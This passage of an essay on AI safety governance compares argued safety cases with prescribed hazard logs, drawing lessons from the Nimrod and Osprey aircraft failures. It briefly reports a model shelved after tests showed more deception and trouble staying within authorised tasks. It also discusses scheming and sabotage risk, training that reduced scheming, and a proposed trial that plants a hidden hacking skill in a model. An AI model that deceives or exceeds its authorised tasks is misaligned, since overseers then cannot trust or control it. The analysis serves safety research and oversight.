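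A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that critics cited this decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, but has to publish the new version and explain the change. An oil company that found its safety case too demanding could propose a new one, but the regulator would have to accept it.

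OpenAI, for example, kept to its framework in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a launch rather than accept the risk. But outsiders know this only because the company and the press disclosed it. They cannot tell how far below the standard the model fell, or whether a stronger competitor would have changed the decision.

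### Greenblatt's forecast

In early 2025, Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, made a forecast about AI that can outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. If a company built such a system within four years, Greenblatt gave the leading companies less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" safety case for it. Such a case would argue thoroughly that the danger was very low, perhaps a total chance below 0.25% that the company would ever cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt also predicted that no company would hold back on its own because it lacked such a case.

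The first prediction depends largely on two technical problems: preventing the world's most capable intelligence services from stealing the model, and ruling out scheming. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that all the available evidence would be favourable, and that even then the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. The company would need a further argument to lower that probability twelvefold, to 0.25%.

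The prediction about holding back depends on competition. A pause long enough to solve these problems might last many years and leave a company unable to compete seriously. Greenblatt added that a relatively responsible company should probably continue anyway, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. But he recognised that the leaders of less responsible companies will also believe their companies are responsible enough to continue, which weakens the argument.

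The forecast's four-year period ends in early 2029, so it is too early to score. The evidence so far mostly supports it. No published safety case comes near the 0.25% standard. Outside reviewers found only weak support for the claim that Google DeepMind's model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, and METR called the sabotage risk from one Anthropic model "very low but not negligible". The model in the forecast is more capable than these, so it would be harder to show that it is safe. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments matches Greenblatt's expectations even more closely.

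Greenblatt had predicted that companies would spend only a little time on safety delays, and the delays of late 2026 are weaker evidence against that forecast than they may seem. OpenAI shelved a model but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the setback lasted weeks. In the same essay as the legislative outline, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. By contrast, a pause until someone completed a high-assurance case could last for years. The delays do show that a safety concern can change a launch date, which a reader of Greenblatt's forecast might have doubted.

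Greenblatt's forecast looks less accurate on cooperation. It treated coordination between companies as unlikely, partly because almost none of them showed public interest in it. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the call, as had Elon Musk. So far they have only endorsed the idea, which commits them to little. But the forecast was about companies acting without strong regulation, and Greenblatt said that a pause imposed on every major developer would change it. A legal requirement to write a safety case would do little by itself unless an official could stop every company that failed.

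### The case for government-set rules

This is probably the best reason for governments to set the limits. A company that holds back a model on its own loses customers to rivals that do not, and a rule that binds them all removes that penalty. The people at risk also have no other way to take part in the decision. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) organised a letter asking Senate leaders to have government, "not AI companies", set mandatory, enforceable standards, and to have independent auditors check them. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise holds that decisions about frontier risks belong to representative government, not to companies acting alone.

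Supporters can point to precedents. In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models and notes that the United States has long checked products that affect many people's health and safety before they go on sale. Common standards would also help after an accident, because a court deciding whether the developer was careless about H1 could compare the developer's filter with the one the rules required.

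The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to write the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology annotated OpenAI's plan and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The certified assessors who would carry them out did not exist either. The institute expects these to take years to build. Its criticism applies even more to the November proposal, which would have agencies publish hazard levels within six months. Agencies could meet that deadline by adopting existing tests, but the levels would then have those tests' weaknesses along with the government's authority.

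ARI's policy blueprint (2026) proposes that the government set binding standards for each developer's framework and revise them regularly, drawing on industry practice, its own technical work and independent experts. At first, government examiners would check compliance. Accredited private verifiers would help only once there was a market that could resist capture by the companies. The revisions would keep the rules from becoming outdated, but if the agencies rely mainly on industry practice, they will start from documents whose median score was 18%.

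### The case for developer-written justification

The argument for leaving the justification to developers is the general one for safety cases: developers know their own systems best and can change their methods without waiting for a new rule. A government standard for H1 might require a filter and a red team, and a company could supply both without showing that the filter would stop a determined criminal.

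These advantages depend on someone checking the argument. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A false claim in a published framework could therefore go undetected for a long time. It would be illegal under SB 53, but an enforcer could act only after discovering that it was false.

Under the Senate's duty-of-care draft, the company would still choose its safeguards and argue for them, but the final decision would move to the government, which could demand proof and block the model. "Reasonable steps" is a vague standard, and companies will say that whatever their competitors do is reasonable. American courts have rejected that defence before. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings,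 although few owners supplied them at the time. Commerce Department officials could likewise reject the defence if every company's filters were too weak.

Government officials who accept the remaining risk would need staff who could assess that risk. A defence official asked to accept a High risk can consult government engineers who have followed the programme for years. The commerce secretary would have to hire people who could examine a frontier model and its filter, and would compete for them with the companies that build such models.

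## Paperwork failures in both approaches and the evidence that either works

An organisation can have people who are able to assess a risk and still fail to assess it. Before RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, Britain's Ministry of Defence had assigned engineers to the aircraft, paid for a safety case and hired an independent adviser. The American military kept a long record of known hazards in its V-22 Osprey, and crews have died from hazards listed in that record.

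### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, refuelled from a tanker in flight. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

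An ordinary method would have been enough to find this hazard. Design choices and modifications over decades had put fuel close to a very hot pipe, in a compartment with no extinguisher. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, described the safety case as the best opportunity to identify the risk. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, and the ministry's project team finished it. In the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

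The trouble with the Nimrod safety case began with the belief among the people involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When everyone already believes a system is safe, writing its safety case becomes a clerical job, and engineers tend to choose low probabilities for hazards. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the safety case rated a fuel leak "Improbable", meaning a remote chance of it happening to one aircraft in the life of the fleet. The fleet's fault records showed about 40 leaks a year.

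Thirty years of flying without such a fire was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If we treat each year as an independent trial, the record is consistent, by the 3/*n* rule, with an annual chance of a fire as high as about 10%. The record also came from when the aircraft were younger. The RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s and kept postponing its retirement, and crews and engineers had long regarded fuel leaks as normal.

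When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40% of the hazards in the log were still open, including the fatal one. Open entries can be useful for showing where work remains, but Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete.

The defence technology company QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, should have noticed. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, did not read BAE Systems' reports, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and endorsed the work anyway. The customer accepted the supposedly finished safety case during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ had the independence and access that reviewers of AI companies ask for, but these help only if the reviewer reads the documents.

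The ministry's team then worked through the hazards BAE Systems had left open. It rated the risk of fuel reaching the hot pipe "Tolerable", and the aircraft kept flying with the same pipe and no extinguisher. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, could have told the team how often fuel leaked, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The most important mistakes in the Nimrod safety case were in the hazard log: a probability that contradicted the fault records, an entry left open at handover, and a rating used to close that entry without a repair. A contractor working to MIL-STD-882E could make all of them. Critics often cite the Nimrod as a failure of safety cases, and Leveson's warning about people who set out to prove a system safe fits it well. The argument's conclusion that the aircraft was safe was a further mistake, because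 the log it relied on was unfinished. Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York, had warned about this pattern, in which a diagram includes the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to a log where the position is less straightforward.

The inquiry had no statutory powers and sat in ministry premises with some seconded ministry staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought its conclusions and its naming of the people at fault removed any doubt this might raise about its independence.

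### The "risk case" proposal

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many were written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and who made them long partly to justify the bill. The writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. The format was so repetitive that secretaries at some consultancies had written whole cases. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and paid little attention to whether the conclusions were right. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that satisfy a requirement without making anyone safer.

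Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inquiry began publishing its findings in 2001, before the Nimrod safety case was finished.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but shorten them, write them in-house and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. Each type of aircraft would have a single case, backed by a single risk register. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to remind everyone that the job was to manage risk rather than to assume safety. Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, had made the related point that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. The Nimrod case left 40% of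 the hazards open, so it could hardly have supported that claim.

The ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's new name, and British military aircraft still have safety cases. The rejection probably did little harm, because a new title, like a warning label, works only if people take notice of it. The military standard ranks warning labels near the bottom of its list of controls. Anthropic's "risk reports" already have the kind of name Haddon-Cave wanted, and Anthropic still uses them to argue that the risk is low. His recommendations about who should write a case, and who should be able to use it, address what went wrong more directly. In 2017 he still described safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly.

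### The Osprey's record of known hazards

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it, and a joint programme office within Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages it. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. On 12 December 2025, NAVAIR and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, both released reviews of the aircraft.

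The Osprey programme's engineers record hazards in "system safety risk assessments", using the codes of MIL-STD-882E. A hazard rated I-D is Catastrophic in severity and Remote in probability, which makes it a Serious risk. According to U.S. Air Force guidance, that service's rules for such assessments conform to the standard. The Osprey's managers are in the Navy, but they use the same categories, and under the same departmental rule, representatives of the users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious risk. The Osprey is therefore a reasonable example of the task-based approach in use, although it entered service in 2007, before the current edition of the standard.

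#### How long the entries stayed open

The Osprey programme did much of the prescribed work. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports 79 risk assessments since 2010. By June 2025 the programme office had closed 45 of them, meaning it had put controls in place and accepted the remaining risk. Of the other 34, six covered general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, and the remaining 28 had a median age of about nine years.

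NAVAIR's own figures were just as poor. The Osprey's unresolved catastrophic risks had been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other Navy aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025). Twelve of them were rated I-D, more than on any other Navy aircraft. The F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks, but The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that only two were I-D.

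In four years, the Osprey had 12 accidents in the military's most serious class, and seven involved part failures that engineers had already entered in NAVAIR's risk database, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). NAVAIR attributed catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12 to risks the programme had identified but not dealt with in time.

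#### The flawed gears

The Osprey crash off Japan in November 2023, which killed eight people, shows that an accurate entry does not necessarily protect anyone. The steel in the aircraft's gears occasionally contains impurities that are too small for inspectors to find but can start a crack. *Flawed metal & failed communication* (The Air Current, 2024) reports that NAVAIR and the manufacturers had known about these impurities since 2011. Investigators suspected that an impurity caused the crash but could not prove it, because the failing gearbox destroyed the evidence.

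Engineers at Bell, which is responsible for the gearbox, estimated the risk by multiplying several factors. They had data on how often gears cracked and could work out how much critical gear material each aircraft carried, but they had no good way to estimate how often a cracked gear would destroy the gearbox before the pilot could land. In 2014 they assumed 50%, supposing that in the other half of cases the gear would shed metal chips, a sensor would warn the crew, and the pilot would land safely.

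The flight manual did not require a prompt landing. A pilot could continue after the first two warnings and choose where and when to land after the third. The programme office had not told pilots about the flaw that made the warnings important. The rating therefore relied on prompt landing as a control, but nobody had made sure that pilots would land promptly.

An assumption like this can decide the rating. Suppose engineers estimate 0.7 catastrophic failures per million flight hours, assuming that in half of all cases of cracked gears the pilots land early and safely. That rate makes the hazard Improbable and the risk Medium. If pilots don't land early, the rate is 1.4 per million, which makes the hazard Remote and the risk Serious. The department's rules at the time required agreement from the users' representatives for a Serious risk but not for a Medium one.

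Bell's actual estimates fell on both sides of the line, and assessments in 2012, 2014 and 2020 identified Serious risks. When an investigator asked whether the Air Force had ever accepted the 2014 and 2020 risks, the programme's safety principal answered, "Those risks were not processed." The Philadelphia Inquirer reported NAVAIR's finding that the programme office did not formally assess or accept the gear risk until March 2024. The earlier assessments that The Air Current obtained contradict the finding that the risk had not been assessed, but both accounts agree that it had not been accepted. Under MIL-STD-882E, someone with authority should have accepted the risk before any crew flew with it.

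Ten earlier component failures in flight had produced the same warnings, and all ten aircraft had landed safely. On the day of the crash, the crew received the first warning 49 minutes before the gearbox failed. At the third warning, they were about ten miles from a suitable airfield, but the pilot continued towards Okinawa, nearly 300 nautical miles away over open water. The pilot recalled an earlier flight with more than 100 such warnings in about 15 minutes, all caused by a single sliver of metal.

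The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributed the accident to the pilot's decisions as well as the gearbox. It also found that safety assessments had received "insufficient treatment at the program level" and that poor communication had limited the services' chances to reduce the risk themselves. These failures make the pilot's decisions easier to understand.

Crews must now land as soon as practical after the first warning and as soon as possible after the second, and must stay within 30 minutes of a landing site. These rules restrict some missions, but the Air Force could have adopted them years earlier had it known about the assessments. NAVAIR expects that fitting a permanent repair throughout the fleet will take until the early 2030s. Purer steel should cut failures from impurities by 85%, but a December 2024 assessment found that the risk would still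 be rated I-D. The filter for H1, the network break-in, is likewise a large improvement that leaves the risk level unchanged.

#### What the log could not hold

The log also had weaknesses that prompt action would not have fixed. Each entry rates one hazard, so no single entry shows the total risk. If 12 hazards each cause a catastrophe once per million flight hours, the aircraft as a whole suffers one about every 83,000 hours. The Osprey's record is better than that, with three catastrophic outcomes from the 12 hazards in a fleet that had flown more than 700,000 hours by 2024. Either the engineers' estimates were too high or the controls were reducing the risk. Still, one such hazard alone would be expected to cause fewer than one catastrophe in that time. NAVAIR admitted that it does not regularly re-examine an aircraft's airworthiness as its risks accumulate.

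GAO also found that Osprey units regarded overworked maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew as top safety concerns. The programme office ruled these out of scope because the services control staffing and training. The log therefore mostly left out human error in operating the aircraft, which accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that the services reported for serious accidents. Failures of parts and systems accounted for 73.

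The programme can reasonably defend its record by pointing to successes that a list of open entries leaves out. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) lists 29 catastrophic risks eliminated since 2006 and 176 safety-related hardware changes, and NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the aircraft is airworthy under its current controls. But the same slides cite about 50 safety analyses a year, and several such analyses had covered the flawed gears.

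Reviewers had examined the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017, but NAVAIR found that nobody had tracked whether the programme carried out their recommendations. The Defense Department agreed with all five recommendations in GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), but they were all still open in July 2026.

### What the two failures have in common

Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay* finds "strong echoes" of the Nimrod in how the Osprey's managers handled the gear risk. But the Nimrod safety case reached the wrong conclusion and so gave the ministry no reason to act, and better analysis might have saved the aircraft. The Osprey's engineers were often roughly right, but their managers did not act promptly. The crews needed someone to read the analysis and change how they flew.

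Despite that difference, the causes are similar, and an AI company could repeat them. The last column lists signs a reviewer could look for.

| Cause | Nimrod | Osprey | Sign in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work had no consequence | The ministry accepted a case with 40% of hazards open | Crews flew for years with unresolved catastrophic risks | A safeguard stays "planned" from one model's report to the next, and releases continue |
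| The people running the system were left out | Staff at the base hardly knew the case existed | Pilots did not know about the gear flaw | Staff who monitor accounts cannot say what the safety case assumes they will do |
| Survival counted as proof | 30 years of flying | Ten failures in flight that ended in safe landings | The company cites months of public use as evidence against a rare catastrophe |
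| A rating contradicted what people did or knew | "Improbable" leaks, about 40 times a year | Pilots assumed to land promptly | The filter's failure rate comes from a test, and nobody has compared it with actual use |
| Reviews did not lead to changes | The adviser approved reports it had not read | Nobody tracked earlier recommendations | An auditor confirms that the company followed its framework, but not that the framework is adequate |

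Some AI documents are more likely than others to become mere paperwork. A framework published to comply with California's SB 53 is a likely example, because a company can obey that law without making a model safe. The model reports that Europe's Code of Practice requires are also vulnerable, because a company has to produce one for every model, often close to a launch date, and the easiest way is to edit the last one. A reviewer could compare successive reports and ask why a section has not changed when the model has.

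Safety cases for AI may be more vulnerable to the "safe anyway" assumption than the people writing them expect. METR drew some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 from weeks of public use without a major incident. That reasoning is sensible for harms that would have shown up within weeks, but it becomes less reliable as the harm gets rarer and the model's uses change. The same kind of reasoning misled the Nimrod's engineers, who were relying on 30 years of service.

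The speed of AI development could also hide old hazards. An Osprey entry can stay open for nine years because the aircraft remains in service, but an AI company may replace a model within months and open a new log for its successor, where every hazard looks recent. If H1 has been open through five models, the log should give the date when staff first recorded it. Otherwise nobody could calculate the age of unresolved risks, the figure that exposed the Osprey programme.

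Suppose the safety case for H1 assumes that staff review a suspicious account within an hour. A reviewer visits the monitoring team and finds a two-day backlog. The assumption may have been true when the company had fewer users, but an intruder now has two days to use the model. The reviewer could not have learned about the backlog from the safety case, which is a strong reason to interview the people who do the work. Haddon-Cave and GAO both relied heavily on evidence of this kind.

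Haddon-Cave complained about bulky documents that nobody read, but a five-page safety case can be just as empty. A reviewer learns less from a document's length than from what the company changed because of it. The company might have added a safeguard, delayed a launch or withdrawn a claim. OpenAI can point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved after alignment tests. If a company has written ten safety cases without ever changing a decision, its models may all have been safe, but it is more likely that its staff wrote the cases after the decisions.

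### The evidence that safety cases work

Two bad examples do not show whether a method usually works, and neither would a few good ones. The obvious test, comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases, reveals little because major accidents are so rare.

An industry that averages two major accidents a decade has about a 41% chance of having one or none in the next ten years, even if the underlying rate doesn't change. A decade that good after the industry adopts safety cases is therefore weak evidence that they work. Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when companies are already replacing equipment, retraining staff and paying closer attention. Any of these changes could explain an improvement after Piper Alpha.

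Researchers have therefore mostly studied something other than accidents. *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2013) describes how a developer would assure the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, first by building an assurance case and then by following prescriptive guidelines. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard needs an argument to explain why the evidence shows that this particular software is safe.

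The comparison shows what a developer must do under each method and supports the view that the methods share much of their evidence. It cannot show which method produces safer brakes, because the same researchers, who specialise in safety cases, worked through both halves, and neither result was used in flight. A fairer trial would give the same system to separate teams, hide known faults in it, and count how many each team found.

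For a broader NASA-funded study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill spent a year surveying more than 50 publications and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. They grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits and, for each, described how it is supposed to arise, the evidence for and against it, and the caveats. These include the claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better than prescriptive rules, organise information more effectively, and offer a more efficient route to certification.

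This was a useful step because "safety cases organise information better" can be tested, while "safety cases work" is too vague. An experimenter could give reviewers the same facts in two formats and time how long they take to find a planted gap. But a survey of publications and practitioners can mainly show what experienced people believe and why. Practitioners who have built careers on a method are likely to think well of it, and they rarely learn what would have happened without it.

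The Nimrod safety case is a counterexample to at least two of the claims. It missed the most important hazard, so it was not comprehensive. It also blurred responsibility. The manufacturer left work for the ministry, the ministry relied on the manufacturer and the adviser, and the adviser had never settled its own role. The disaster shows that the benefits depend on how people carry out the work, so a company cannot assume it will get them by writing a safety case. However, one disaster doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens.

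In their 2020 paper on criticisms of safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also found little good evidence of the method's benefits. Their judgement carries extra weight because they had good reason to defend the method. Habli and Hawkins had worked on the 2013 comparison, and they are based at York, where Goal Structuring Notation was developed.

Later work on AI has not filled this gap in the evidence. The nearest thing to a test is the review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, whose findings are some evidence that written arguments help critics find flaws. The reviewers did not give a second team the same material in the form of a hazard log, so nobody knows whether that team would have found fewer flaws.

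### Whether prescribed standards have better evidence

The task-based approach needs evidence that it works too, though its supporters sometimes write as if only the newer method did. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, an account of a workshop on software safety standards, Graydon and Holloway (2015) observe that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards are the reason. Experienced suppliers, cautious designs, trained pilots and regulators who investigate every crash may also contribute. Graydon and Holloway consider relying on a standard without knowing whether it works to be an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data.

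The Osprey's accident rates show how hard it would be to isolate the effect of a safety standard. Between the 2015 and 2022 fiscal years, the Marine Corps had about 8.6 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours and the Air Force about 50.6. Both flew versions of the same aircraft under the same programme office and risk-rating scheme, yet the Air Force's rate was nearly six times as high. Its long-range special operations missions may explain part of the difference, and its much smaller fleet makes its rate less stable. If mission, crew and chance can change the rate this much under one standard, a modest benefit from a different standard would be almost impossible to detect.

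NAVAIR's comparison across aircraft is a little more informative. Catastrophic risks had stayed open far longer on the Osprey than on other Navy aircraft, where the average was six years, though the same command oversees them all. The Osprey's novel design and its three sets of users make repairs harder to agree on and pay for. Even so, the difference suggests that results depend heavily on money and management, which a standard for hazard logs cannot provide. Six years is also slow, so the problem was not limited to one troubled programme.

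One advantage of prescribed work is that its hazard log makes neglect easier to detect, even if it does not prevent it. Engineers had dated and rated every entry in the Osprey's log, so auditors could calculate how long its risks had been open and compare that with other aircraft. Nobody could do the same for Britain's safety cases, and it took a full inquiry to discover how bad the Nimrod's was. But the log is evidence of how well people follow the process, and neither GAO nor NAVAIR set out to test whether a programme that closes its entries in two years has fewer accidents than one that takes ten.

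Practitioners in both traditions lack accident data showing that their methods make systems safer. NIST had no such evidence for its AI framework in 2023 either. An AI company that claims to follow "proven" practice from aviation or nuclear power is relying on those industries' good safety records, but nobody has established how much safety cases or hazard logs contributed to them.

Researchers could test both methods more easily on AI than on aircraft, because they can copy a model cheaply and train it so that they know the correct release decision in advance. They could train one model to have a hidden skill at breaking into networks and a second model to lack it. Several teams would assess each model by keeping a prescribed hazard log, and several others by writing a safety case, without knowing which model they had. The researchers would then count how many teams using each method correctly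 decided whether to release their model. A planted skill might be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and volunteers would not have a launch date to meet. But the trial would measure whether each method leads people to the right decision, which nobody has managed to do in decades of using them on aircraft.

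## Putting prescribed work inside an argued case

An AI company can use both methods without waiting for such a trial. A safety case needs evidence and prescribed work produces it, so the company can keep a hazard log, run the required tests and then argue from the results. British defence contractors already have instructions for doing this. An annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) covers contractors who work to the American standard MIL-STD-882E. According to the annex, following that standard should produce much of the necessary evidence, but not the safety case itself. The contractor must therefore write the safety assessment report that MIL-STD-882E treats as optional (Task 301) and add a structured argument to it.

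Contractors can base their hazard log on the American one, but they have to rework the risk matrix so that it deals with risk to life and shows whether each risk is tolerable and meets the ALARP test. They must also add work on cyber security, which MIL-STD-882E does not directly address. An AI developer would need the same addition for H1, the network break-in, because a thief could run the stolen model without the filter.

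### How the records support the argument

In the combined design, each prescribed record supports a particular claim, and the argument explains why the record is good enough. The table shows how this might work for H1.

| Prescribed record | Claim it supports | What the argument must add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | The company has found the ways an unskilled user could break into a network with the model's help | Why the list is complete enough |
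| Training record | The model refuses to help with attacks | Why the training also works on requests unlike the examples |
| Red team report | The filter stops people who try to get past it | Why criminals would do no better than the red team |
| Version history | The company tested the model it is releasing | Why any later changes do not matter |
| Monitoring records | Staff review suspicious accounts within an hour | Why they could still do so with more users |

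A hazard log has no field for the last column, and an argument without the records in the first would be mostly assertion.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. These documents do provide the raw material, but to turn a system card into a hazard log, the developer would have to give every hazard an owner, a status and the date staff first recorded it.

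Using both methods does not guarantee a good result. The Nimrod had a hazard log and a safety argument, and its managers accepted the argument while 40% of the hazards were still open. A reviewer could guard against this by requiring every open hazard to appear in the safety case as a defeater, so that anyone who reads the conclusion also sees the unfinished work. The reviewer could also require every document to support a named claim, which would let the company drop paperwork that supports nothing.

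The British standard also provides for what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "command summary". This document gives the person who manages the risk from day to day the essential safety information, including the assumptions and limits on safe use. The Nimrod and Osprey crews could have used one. For H1, the head of the monitoring team would learn from it that the safety case assumes suspicious accounts are reviewed within an hour, and so would know that a two-day backlog undermines the case as well as being a staffing problem.

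### Evidence about the model and evidence about its development

Product evidence is about how the model behaves, and includes test scores, red team results and incidents after release. Process evidence is about how the developer built the model and who did the work. It includes records of training data, design reviews, staff qualifications and audits.

High-consequence industries want both product tests and evidence of careful development because each can partly cover the other's weakness. No affordable test programme can show that an aircraft system fails only once in a billion hours, so the manufacturer also has to show that competent people designed and checked it carefully. But a competent team can follow every procedure and still make something dangerous, so the manufacturer has to test the product too. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case relied on the same reasoning in their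 third counter-case.

The British standard requires diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. Suppose two kinds of evidence each have a one in ten chance of making a dangerous model look safe. The chance that both mislead is one in 100 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if both depend on the same faulty test software. Ten more tests using that software would not help much, but a record showing that an engineer had checked it would help.

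Process evidence is harder to interpret for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can explain how a thicker part resists cracking, while an AI developer often has to train a model to find out what a change does. The British standard recognises part of this problem. If contractors cannot trace a safety requirement to the part of a machine-learning system that implements it, they must offer other arguments so that the hazard log remains valid.

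The two kinds of evidence are most persuasive when they concern the same step. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, a training method that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The training record shows what the developers changed, and the tests show how behaviour differed afterwards. In the safety case, the developers still have to explain why the improvement would continue outside the tests.

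For now, process evidence is probably most useful for showing that test results can be trusted. If novices using the model solve only 8 of 40 hacking exercises, a reviewer needs to know who ran the trial and whether anyone retrained the model afterwards.

Some important process evidence is also hard to require. The Ministry of Defence considers safety culture very important but places no requirements on it, because a contract cannot enforce it. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, but it could still ask for signs of a good culture, such as how often staff objections had delayed a release.

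### How far the standards have converged

The British standard became firmer in its October 2023 edition, when the ministry changed every "should" requirement in the main volume to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Companies bidding for a contract must also submit a clause-by-clause compliance matrix. The guidance has four levels: full compliance, full compliance by an alternative method, partial compliance and a waiver. Bidders must explain any departure, and only the ministry can approve it.

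This resembles the American system of tasks, but the ministry does not prescribe methods of analysis. Contractors choose their own and justify the choice in the safety case. Some of the firm requirements also make contractors argue more honestly. For example, contractors must do engineering work that can find "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. Leveson wants people to look for ways a system could be unsafe, and this rule requires something close to that.

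American engineers have moved in the other direction. In January 2014 a committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, sponsored a two-day workshop on safety cases in Huntsville, Alabama. Staff from the US Army, the Missile Defense Agency, NASA and large defence contractors attended. John McDermid of York presented the British method, and others presented MIL-STD-882E and its civilian counterparts.

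The participants agreed that safety cases belonged among the world's best safety practices. They liked that engineers set out at the start what they will have to show and that independent experts review the result, two strengths they found lacking in the American standards. They also listed drawbacks, including more work at the beginning and the need for training and extensive oversight by qualified people. Their agreement shows that experienced American engineers found the method attractive, but they were comparing descriptions of methods, not accident records or trials.

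The SAE committee endorsed the recommendations the next day and began planning to include safety cases in a later edition of its system safety standard. Under SAE's revised version, GEIA-STD-0010A, developers should reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", a British phrase. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* (2018), a conference presentation, reported that American engineers were adopting safety cases for medical devices, defence aviation, cars and, more recently, civil aviation. The convergence is incomplete, because the mandatory core of MIL-STD-882E still requires no overall safety argument.

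### Whether to turn arguments into fixed rules

Once several developers have made a successful argument, a regulator could turn it into a rule for everyone. Clymer and colleagues suggested this, calling it "concretising" safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case should change with the system and its setting. A fixed rule would also remove the freedom to choose a method, which they regard as the main reason for using safety cases.

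Their objection applies most strongly to reasoning. If a regulator approved one inability argument for H1 and told every company to copy it, staff could fill in the scores without asking whether the exercises still resembled real attacks. But Feakins and colleagues suggest that industry standards similar to safety integrity levels could help AI developers.

A regulator with few experts has a practical reason to want some fixed rules. Suppose 12 companies each release a model every three months, or 48 models a year. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Reviewing every model as thoroughly would take about 192 person-months, which is a year of full-time work for 16 specialists. A regulator with ten specialists would have only 120 person-months available.

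| Use of 120 person-months | Models with a basic check | Models with a full review | Models with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews only | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| A half-month basic check of every model, then full reviews | 48 | 24 | 0 |

The second plan includes six fewer full reviews so that every model gets at least a basic check. The regulator could use the remaining 24 full reviews for models with large gains in ability or new kinds of access. This plan works only if an official can do the basic check quickly, which requires companies to submit the same records and tests in the same form.

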